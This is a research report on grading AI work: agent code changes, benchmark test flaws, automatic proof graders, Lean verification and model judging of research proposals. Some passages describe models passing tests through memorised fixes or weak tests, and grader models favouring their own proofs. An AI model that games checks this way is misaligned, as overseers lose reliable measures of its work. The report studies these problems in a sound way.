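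Maintainers also accept faulty work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI changes meant to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with checkable tests, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them could not show whether the change had worked. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, likewise suspected that merge decisions were an unreliable measure of an agent's ability, and studied 11,048 closed AI changes to find out why they were merged or rejected.

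METR's agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models are now old, and METR's *Notes* listed no rerun with newer ones as of mid-November 2026.

FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built at the AI company Cognition, is the closest thing to a rerun. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. The scores don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks differ from METR's and maintainers set the criteria in advance instead of reading each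 solution. Newer models have since appeared, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) separates the two questions more cleanly, with one set of tests for whether a change fixes the issue and another for requirements that maintainers raised in code review, such as compatibility. Many changes passed the first set but failed the second. Automated tests could therefore catch some of what METR's maintainers objected to, once somebody has written the requirement down.

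### When the tests are too strict

METR assumed maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed 31 failing changes covering 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit casts doubt on the assumption. OpenAI picked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

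One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose. A solution that uses any other name crashes the tests before they check any diagrams. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

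OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 if the others are all fine. It also doesn't contradict METR's one in 27, because OpenAI counted tasks on which the tests could reject a sound solution, and an agent can fail such a task with a bad solution too. Still, 27 issues are too few to rule out a noticeable number of wrongful failures.

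When an over-strict test requires a detail that nobody could work out from the task, passing it is evidence that the model has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

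OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

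By then the best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed some of them, by guessing a hidden requirement, reproducing a memorized copy of the original fix, or satisfying a test that checks too little.

Auditors disagree about which error is more common. In OpenAI's audit, engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and agents did so in 4.1%. The LessWrong audit, which used Claude to examine 100 random tasks, found lenient tests much more often and at one point calls them the most common problem. The methods may explain part of this difference, because OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which would not include unsound solutions that passed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) says every leaderboard should publish its audit results and the hidden requirements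 its tests assume, which would at least let outsiders compare such findings.

Adding tests catches more wrong code but can also reject more sound code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) sampled 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python web framework, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Sixty failed a strengthened set of tests and 30 passed it. The researchers then checked the changes and judged that seven of the 60 that failed were sound and had been rejected because the new tests required a particular detail, such as a helper's name or the wording of a message. An eighth had failed because the test was broken. Three of the 30 that passed were wrong, each on an input that the tests didn't cover.

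Some newer benchmarks adapt the tests to the solution. FrontierCode uses a language model to adjust function names or error messages in the tests (or in the submitted code) so that they match, then runs the tests as usual. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent write tests to suit each solution, following recipes from experts. This should let the solution that didn't call its function `get_annotation` pass. But a model allowed to change the tests may also remove a requirement that mattered. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% refers only to false positives, so it is unclear how well the adapted tests avoid each type of error.

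### Why coverage is a weak guide

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Branch coverage counts how many possible outcomes of each decision in the code, such as the true and false sides of an `if`, occur during testing.

An older study by Edwards, described in *How do students test software units?* (Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues, 2021), shows that tests with high coverage can still miss most bugs. Students in a data structures course wrote tests for their own programs, and their grades depended on branch coverage. Their coverage averaged 95.4%, but when Edwards ran their tests on everyone's programs, the tests caught only 13.6% of the known bugs. About 90% of the tests were the same, and nearly all of them tried only the ordinary case, which is known as happy-path testing. This was one course, and grading by coverage gave students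 little reason to test further once every branch had run.

An exercise from Bijlsma and colleagues' study shows how this happens. A program is supposed to find the longest run of days below zero in a list of temperatures, but it starts its counter at −1 instead of 0. A single test with the temperatures 3, −1, −1 and 4 runs every branch, and the program correctly answers 2. The first day resets the counter, so the fault appears only when the frost starts on the first day. The printed program has a second fault that the same test misses. It records a run only when a day without frost follows, so it ignores any frost that lasts to the end of the list.

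Submission B compares two sums in one line with no branches, so any one of the three sample tests gives it full coverage. Coverage shows which code never ran, but an unsound method can run in full and still give the right answer on every test.

### Building a test that catches Submission B

The simplest precaution is to hide some of the tests. *Reading Between the Lines* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2021) studied a Brown University course in which students saw their programs' results on the staff's tests only after the deadline. A hidden pair of anagrams such as "listen" and "silent" catches Submission D, which has no stored answer for it. Submission B still gives the right answer, because hiding a test doesn't make it more thorough.

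Random tests would do better. If one failure is enough to reject a program, 100 random pairs of two-letter strings catch B about 90% of the time. But they usually miss a program that always returns false, because three out of four such sets contain no anagrams.

Property-based tests make random inputs more useful by checking a rule that every correct output must satisfy. They also help avoid false negatives when a question has several right answers. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi give the example of the mode, the most frequent value in a list. When two values tie, a test that accepts only one of them is unfair, but a property-based test can check that the output is one of the most frequent values. Students found this difficult, and staff often had to remind them of the method even after two assignments devoted to such tests.

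A tester might check two properties of an anagram program, that it returns true for any word and a shuffled copy of it, and false for any word and a copy with one letter replaced by a different one. The first property catches the program that always returns false. B satisfies both every time, because replacing one letter always changes the sum. To catch B, the tester has to know or guess what its author believed.

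Examplar, a tool developed at Brown, builds tests from beliefs of this kind. It checks whether students have understood a problem, ideally before they start programming. Course staff write one or more correct programs, called wheats, and several wrong ones, called chaffs. Students write examples of what the program should do. If a wheat fails an example, the example is wrong. If a chaff passes every example, the examples are not thorough enough. "The median of 1, 2 and 3 is 2" is true, but a chaff that computes the mean also gives 2. Adding an example with 1, 2 and 6 catches this chaff, because the median is 2 and the mean is 3.

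*Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, explains why the choice of chaffs (deliberately wrong programs) matters. Software can produce huge numbers of wrong programs by randomly changing a correct one, but most of them don't reflect anything a student would think. Staff at Brown had refined their own chaffs over several years and still failed to predict most of the misunderstandings. The researchers therefore started from examples that students had got wrong. For instance, a student who writes that the median of 1, 3 and 2 is 3 probably thinks the median is the middle item of the list as given.

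Students wrote more than 4,000 wrong examples for three assignments in 2020, and two experts took a month to analyse 277 of them by hand. To group the rest, the researchers wrote programs that each broke one part of the correct behaviour, and ran every example on all of them. They grouped examples with the same pattern of passes and failures, and used the largest groups to design new chaffs (deliberately incorrect programs). On data from the 2021 course, the new chaffs identified misunderstandings better than the staff's latest set. The evidence covers three assignments at one selective university, so other courses would probably need their own chaffs.

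Examplar tests the students' examples, but a teacher can use the same idea to check an autograder. For the anagram task, the wheats could be Submission C and a corrected copy of A. B itself can serve as a chaff. Moving one letter forward in the alphabet and another back leaves the sum unchanged, which turns "ad" into "bc" and gives the test:

```python
assert not is_anagram("ad", "bc")
```

Another likely mistake is to compare which letters occur but not how often. Testing the words "aab" and "abb" catches this mistake. Prasad and colleagues found a similar mistake in an assignment on comparing documents, where students may record whether a word appears instead of counting it. In the table, D returns false for any pair it hasn't stored.

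| Program | Three sample tests | "listen", "silent" | "aab", "abb" | "ad", "bc" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: sorts and compares | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A, with its typing error corrected | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D: returns stored answers | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compares which letters occur | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B: compares sums of codes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

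Each new test catches one wrong program, and neither correct program fails any of them. A much larger set of tests could catch fewer wrong programs. For example, testing every pair of two-letter strings would catch B and D but miss the program that compares which letters occur, because that mistake can appear only in words of three letters or more.

The original A still fails everything, because no choice of inputs can give credit to a program that doesn't compile.

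A test built this way catches the mistake it was designed for and perhaps few others. Suppose a student multiplies the character codes instead of adding them. The product for "ad" is 9,700 and for "bc" 9,702, so the program passes that test and the others in the table. It is still unsound, because "bx" and "ip" both give 11,760. A careful tester might think of multiplication, but would also have to anticipate sums of squares and many other formulas.

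Benchmark builders have begun to test their tests in a similar way, mostly with cruder wrong programs. FrontierCode requires the tests an agent writes to fail on the original, broken code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 17 of the 28 sets of tests would have failed this check. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, Meta's ProgramBench keeps a generated test only if the correct program passes it and a dummy program fails it. Both checks remove tests that almost anything would pass, but a dummy program doesn't make the mistakes that a plausible wrong solution does. A closer equivalent to Examplar would use wrong solutions that AI agents have submitted, and could start with the three faulty Django changes that passed even the strengthened tests.

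## Grading mathematical proofs and reasoning

Tests cover some of a program's possible inputs, whereas a proof is supposed to cover all of them. A mathematician can prove that Submission C, which sorts the letters, is always right without testing any words. The grader of a proof can see the whole method but can't run a proof written in ordinary language, and a false step can sound as convincing as a correct one.

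### Answers, steps and whole arguments

The easiest way to grade mathematics is to compare the final answer with a key. This suits contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The best students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they write proofs. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) cites earlier work in which models near human level on AIME answers scored below 25% on the proofs of the 2025 USAMO. At the time, a high score on answers was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, though models have since become far better at proofs.

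A right answer can follow from a wrong argument when two errors cancel. Suppose an exam asks which value of *x* makes *x*² − 6*x* + 11 smallest, and a student writes:

1. *x*² − 6*x* + 11 = (*x* + 3)² + 2.
2. A square is smallest when it is zero, and (*x* + 3)² is zero at *x* = 3.
3. So the answer is 3.

The answer matches the key, but the first two lines are wrong. Expanding (*x* + 3)² gives 6*x* where the expression has −6*x*, and the square is zero at −3, not 3. These two sign errors would cancel on every question of this kind, so a student who consistently makes both could get full marks on a page of them. A question that asked for the rewritten expression would reveal the first error.

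Step-by-step grading checks whether each line follows from the ones before, and would fail this solution at line 1. Many step-by-step graders stop at the first error, which isn't always the most serious. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with PhD-level training marked all the errors in AI-written proofs and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. Minor slips often came before the serious error, so a grader who stopped early could have recorded a slip and missed the serious error.

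A proof can also fail even when every step is valid, because it proves the wrong thing or leaves out a case. A valid proof that even numbers have even squares doesn't show that a number with an even square must be even.

In whole-proof grading, the grader judges whether the full argument establishes the claim. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar contests score each solution from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, Google's automatic grader, which uses only four of these marks: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for a sound proof with minor gaps, 1 for substantial partial progress, and 0 for everything else. Human olympiad graders also use the marks in between, but they too reserve most of the credit for solutions that essentially work.

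Experts agree fairly well when they mark proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts who marked the same AI-written olympiad proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports 89.6% within one point for research-level problems, but on a scale from 0 to 3. Two people marking at random would be that close 62.5% of the time on this scale, compared with 34% on the olympiad one. The graders in *IMProofBench* gave exactly the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons.

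### How much a marking scheme helps

Ma and colleagues studied what a model needs to mark proofs as an expert would. They collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each write a proof for every problem. Experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts could also credit valid approaches that the scheme didn't list.

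One grading scheme for a USAMO problem about polynomials gives one point for simplifying the problem and two points for each of three later steps. It also caps the total at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed, which is a mild form of gated scoring.

Ma and colleagues then tested six models as graders with different amounts of information. The table shows the average difference, in points, between each grader's marks and the experts'.

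| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader much more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme reduced the error only for o3 and increased it for the other five graders. When o3 had neither, it was especially lenient on bad proofs, scoring those that the experts had marked 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too high.

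Ma and colleagues recommend ProofGrader, which is o3 given both documents and told to accept valid alternative methods. It marks each proof five times and takes the median, which lowers the average error to 0.93 points. It gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. These are probably percentages of all 435 proofs, since they add up to about the share on which ProofGrader was off by two points or more.

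Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had misgraded by a wide margin. It tended to give too much credit to proofs that looked complete. Some followed the marking scheme's outline and others used sophisticated techniques, but their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. When it gave too little credit, it had often penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, deducted marks twice for one flaw, or penalised a proof for not justifying every tiny step.

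Each of the three models that wrote the proofs made its largest grading errors on its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 1.62 points on its own proofs and by about 1.2 points on the others'. Favouritism may explain part of this, since Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average. But o3 gave its own proofs 0.37 points too few.

ProofGrader's accuracy also depended on using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave it newly generated schemes instead, its marks moved further from the experts'. Some of the measured agreement therefore came from sharing a scheme, as in Pathak and colleagues' study of Java programs.

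A grader with an average error of nearly one point can still be useful for choosing among proofs. When ProofGrader picked the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, experts gave its choices an average mark of 4.14. The best available proofs averaged 4.62, while those chosen by a grader that only judged proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. The benefit may not last if the solver keeps adjusting to the grader, because the solver can learn to write proofs that the grader wrongly accepts.

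### The cupcake proof

Ma and colleagues could only use errors that the models happened to make. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in most of them, such as a misapplied theorem or a missing justification. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

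The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and several from DeepSeek and Qwen. Under ordinary prompting, the best score with the reference solution and marking scheme was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 16 marks averaged. Without the two documents, the best was 0.53, from GPT-5 Mini. With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance. The other models' lower scores, and the drop when they worked without a marking scheme, are stronger evidence that they found grading proofs difficult.

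The clearest failures involved a problem about cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each of *n* people gives every cupcake a score of zero or more. Each person can divide the circle into *n* groups of neighbouring cupcakes, with every group worth at least 1 by that person's scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared among the *n* people so that everyone gets at least 1 by their own scores.

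The standard solution starts with one person's stretches and draws a graph linking each person to every stretch worth at least 1 to them. If every group of *k* people is linked to at least *k* stretches in total, Hall's theorem guarantees that everyone can have a different stretch. Otherwise, the solution reduces the problem to a smaller one.

One of the flawed solutions links people to single cupcakes instead of stretches. Suppose there are two people and four cupcakes, and both people score every cupcake ½. Any two neighbouring cupcakes are worth 1 to either person, so each person can take a neighbouring pair. But no single cupcake is worth 1, so the graph has no links and Hall's theorem doesn't help. The rest of the solution depends on that graph, and the solution received a human mark of 0.

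The marking scheme had separate criteria for defining the graph, applying Hall's theorem and reducing the problem. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the graph was wrong and deducted marks for the definition, but gave full credit for the two steps that relied on that graph. Over 16 attempts, it gave an average mark of 5.25 out of 7, and its most common mark was 6.

Kimi K2.5 made a larger error on a flawed cupcake solution that also deserved 0. It gave the solution 7 every time when it had the marking scheme, but without the scheme it listed six major problems and gave an average of 0.69. A marking scheme describes the parts of a correct proof, and a wrong proof with the same outline contains something that matches each part. Submission B could similarly earn marks because it resembles a program that counts letters.

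Across all the solutions, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 Mini and the small Qwen3-8B had lower average errors without the documents than with them. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to smaller models tending to match a proof to the criteria one at a time. They argue that larger models take an early error into account when grading the steps that depend on it. Gemini 3 Pro's marks for the cupcake proof show that large models don't always do this.

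Taking the majority mark from repeated grading didn't fix the leniency, because nearly every attempt shared it. All 16 of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts gave the same mark on 38 of the 48 solutions, and the majority mark was no better than a single attempt's on most measures.

### Arguing for every possible grade

Ospanov and colleagues' remedy is to make the model consider marks it wouldn't normally propose. Their method, MABGrader, is named after the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem about dividing a limited number of attempts among slot machines with unknown payouts. MABGrader treats the eight possible marks as the machines.

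1. The model writes a defence of each mark from 0 to 7, as if that mark were correct.
2. In a separate request, the model rates how fair a defence is from 1 to 5. The method converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1.
3. After one rating for each defence, the method chooses which to rate again, giving preference to defences with high ratings or few ratings so far.
4. After 16 ratings, it returns the mark with the best-supported defence.

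To choose the next defence in step 3, the method calculates a score for each,

average reward + *c*√(2 ln *t* ÷ *N*),

where *t* is the number of the round, *N* is how often the model has rated that defence, and *c* is 0.25. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In round 16 it is 0.29 for a defence with four ratings and 0.59 for one with a single rating. The method would therefore return to a defence with a single reward of 0.75 before one with four perfect rewards.

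MABGrader chose 0 for the cupcake proof. The argument for that mark was that "applying a valid theorem to an invalid, broken graph earns no points." The argument for a 6 depended on the claim that the student had corrected the definition without saying so, which the text didn't support.

The table compares the method with the majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts that used ProofGrader's instructions. The figures are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the human marks.

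| Model | Majority of 16 attempts | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues summarise this as a 26.4% improvement, the average of the four relative gains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four to begin with, gained nothing, so the method may help most with models that grade too generously.

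Most of the benefit seems to come from writing and rating the defences. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.56 when it rated every defence five times, and 0.57 with the bandit method. The bandit method's main advantage was needing only 16 ratings instead of 40.

The method also favours strictness, because a tie goes to the lower mark. On one solution that deserved 5, all 16 ordinary grading attempts gave 7, including one that flagged an algebraic error but classed it as a typo. MABGrader rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally convincing and returned 5 only because of the tie rule. That rule suits a set of solutions with planted errors, but could be unfair to students whose proofs are mostly right. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with new research.

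### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grader can also reach the right verdict on a proof through bad reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested this with 300 short proofs in formal logic, half of them correct. Models had to judge each proof and, if they rejected it, identify the first error.

On short logic proofs, the strongest models could usually justify their verdicts, but the weaker models did much worse when they also had to identify the error. GPT-4o gave the right verdict 51% of the time, close to chance, and its score fell to 23% when its account of the error also had to be correct. The score fell from 92% to 82% for o3, from 95% to 92% for GPT-5.2, and from 97% to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 24 models.

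Some of the weaker models gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then concluded in the space for describing the error that the proof was correct. A program that recorded only the yes-or-no verdict would have missed this contradiction.

The gap is much wider on advanced mathematics written in ordinary language, even for strong models. Kong and colleagues gave 11 models 888 AI-written proofs from undergraduate and doctoral mathematics to grade without reference solutions. Another model compared the graders' reasons with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows four of the 11 graders.

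| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

At these rates, if half the proofs being graded were invalid, about 39% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be invalid, as would 25% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted. Kong and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by keeping proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts had varied, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since July. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 97% of the short logic proofs correctly and rejected fewer than half of the invalid proofs in this test, so success on an easier kind of proof is weak evidence of success on a harder one.

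A reference solution can make grading proofs much easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models the reference solutions to olympiad problems and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with human ones on 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model that anyone can download, agreed with the humans on 87.5% of the proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement, so the differences between the models matter less than how far they all exceeded that baseline.

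In Kong and colleagues' test, the same GPT-OSS-120B rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. It had no reference solutions, which probably explains some of the difference, because the model had to work out for itself what a correct proof would need. This can't explain all of the difference, because the problems were also more advanced and the proofs harder to judge.

Grayzel also tried requiring three cheap models to agree before a proof could pass. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that this rule passed, and the rule rejected 22% of the proofs that humans had passed. A majority vote rejected only 9% of the proofs that humans had passed, but humans had failed about a quarter of the proofs it accepted. Requiring all three models to agree is therefore the better rule when accepting a flawed proof is worse than rejecting a correct one.

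The figures that make proof graders look much better often describe average marks. ProofAutoGrader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human averages at 0.96 and 0.93 on the two parts of Google's benchmark. Errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average, so a grader may rank models well and still be wrong about a particular proof. Google's researchers recommend adding human checks when individual marks matter. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used an automatic grader with a similar correlation of 0.93. It also warns that automatic grades can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, and it treats expert marking as the standard.

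Checking a proof in small steps looks promising for research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs it checked and verified 8 of 11 valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. The same kind of model, asked directly for a verdict, missed the planted flaws and flagged problems in sound proofs. The test covered only 21 proofs, so the system's true error rates could be far from zero.

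*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes an approach between prose and formal proof. It tests graders on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, and its method found more of the known errors with fewer false alarms. Some of the findings counted as false alarms may be real errors that the authors missed or didn't mention.

### What Lean can settle

Computer-checked proof is the strictest form of step-by-step grading. In Lean, the best-known language for it, a mathematician or an AI writes both the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so a proof can't pass by looking complete or using impressive vocabulary. If the kernel accepts the proof and the author hasn't added any assumptions, the theorem follows from Lean's standard axioms.

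Lean gives no partial credit, however. A sound proof with one unfinished step fails just as a worthless one does, much as Submission A fails every test because of a misspelled variable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou met the same problem in their simpler proof language. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 validly derived C from "A and C" but named the rule for extracting the left half instead of the right. Their checker can repair slips like this and continue to the first substantive error, which gives a teacher much more information than a failing result alone.

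In 2025, Ma and colleagues gave a different reason for grading proofs written in prose. They said that translating proofs automatically into a formal language was unreliable and extremely difficult. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, but Lean still cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

The anagram exercise shows how a correct proof can give a false impression. The Lean code below defines the sum of a word's character codes and states two claims about Submission B, with the proofs left out. `s.Perm t` means one list of letters is a rearrangement of the other.

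```lean
def codeSum (s : List Char) : Nat := (s.map Char.toNat).sum

theorem never_rejects_anagrams (s t : List Char) :
    s.Perm t → codeSum s = codeSum t

theorem always_right (s t : List Char) :
    s.Perm t ↔ codeSum s = codeSum t
```

The first claim is true, because rearranging letters doesn't change their sum, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The second is false, because "ad" and "bc" have equal sums. Someone who proved the first and announced that Lean had verified the anagram checker would mislead people, even though the proof was correct. To notice, a reader would have to compare the direction of the implication arrow with the exercise, since checking the proof wouldn't reveal the problem.

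### The Riemann proof

The same questions arise on a far larger scale with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

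A human grader could hardly have checked this proof. Someone reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to get through it once, and a single false step anywhere could make it worthless. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author or rely on a reader's attention.

People still have to check the statement, but that is a much smaller task. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states this in a few lines. The definition of the zeta function takes more work, because the usual formula,

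1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

gives a finite sum only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to other values by a different route.

A careless author might define the zeta function by its infinite series alone. Mathlib's infinite sums take the value 0 when they don't converge, so this version would be zero at ¾ and many other points. The "Riemann hypothesis" for that function is false, and a few lines of Lean could disprove it. The kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but the result would have nothing to do with the real conjecture. Experts therefore have to read the definitions as well as the theorem statement, although they can leave checking the proof to the computer.

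If the statement is right, the proof is conceptually sound in the sense used for programs, meaning that it is valid for the whole problem. Who understands it is a separate question, as it is when a student hands in a working program. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean's certificate would be the same whether Alpöge could explain every step or none.

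On 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, and computer checks reported in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed it too. It adds little to the first version as evidence that the theorem is true, but it is more than 200 times shorter. At one line a second, a person could read it in about 21 hours. Understanding it would take longer, because a line of Lean can take a long time to follow and formal code rarely explains why someone chose an approach. But mathematicians who want to find the main idea, or use it on another problem, have a far better chance with the shorter version.

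Proofs like this give reviewers a reason to assess the explanation separately from the theorem. Lean can verify that the result holds, so reviewers can ask what the idea was and where else it might apply. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, has begun to assess explanations separately by requiring a video in which an author explains the work.

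## Grading research and other open-ended work with language models

A research proposal has no theorem for Lean to check and no output to run tests on, and finding out whether the idea is good may take months of work. An unsound proposal can still look complete. Suppose someone plans to build a lie detector for language models by ordering a model to lie in 1,000 answers and to be honest in 1,000 others, then training a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the two sets apart. The proposal has a clear question, a realistic budget and a separate test set, on which the classifier may well score 99%. But the classifier could be detecting the order to lie, in which case it would miss a model that lies without being told to. Like Submission B, which compares sums of character codes, it would pass its tests with a method that doesn't solve the problem.

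### Setting up a model grader

Researchers use several formats to have language models grade open-ended work. In pairwise choice, the model reads two proposals and gives the probability that one is better. In single scoring, it reads one proposal and scores it, for example from 1 to 5. In a rubric tree, the model answers many small yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers using weights.

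Graders who choose between pairs don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but they have to make many more judgements. Comparing every pair among 135 proposals takes 9,045 judgements, while scoring them individually takes 135.

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. If the grader compares pairs of proposals, they count how often it picks the one the expert preferred, where guessing would give 50%. If it scores proposals one at a time, they can turn the scores into preferences and count those the same way, or calculate the correlation with experts' scores. If it works through a tree of small questions, they compare the answers to each question. All of these methods treat the experts as right, which is a strong assumption given how much experts disagree about research ideas.

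### How researchers' preferences became an answer key

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They built the answer key in several steps:

1. They collected 93 human-written proposals from a research fellowship at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question each might answer. After adding questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they had 45.
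2. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Model graders and an AI agent cut these to three, and the model rewrote each in 200 to 250 words.
3. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal and stated how confident they were.
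4. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone could then revise their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test item if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten items, which reduced 166 items to 92.

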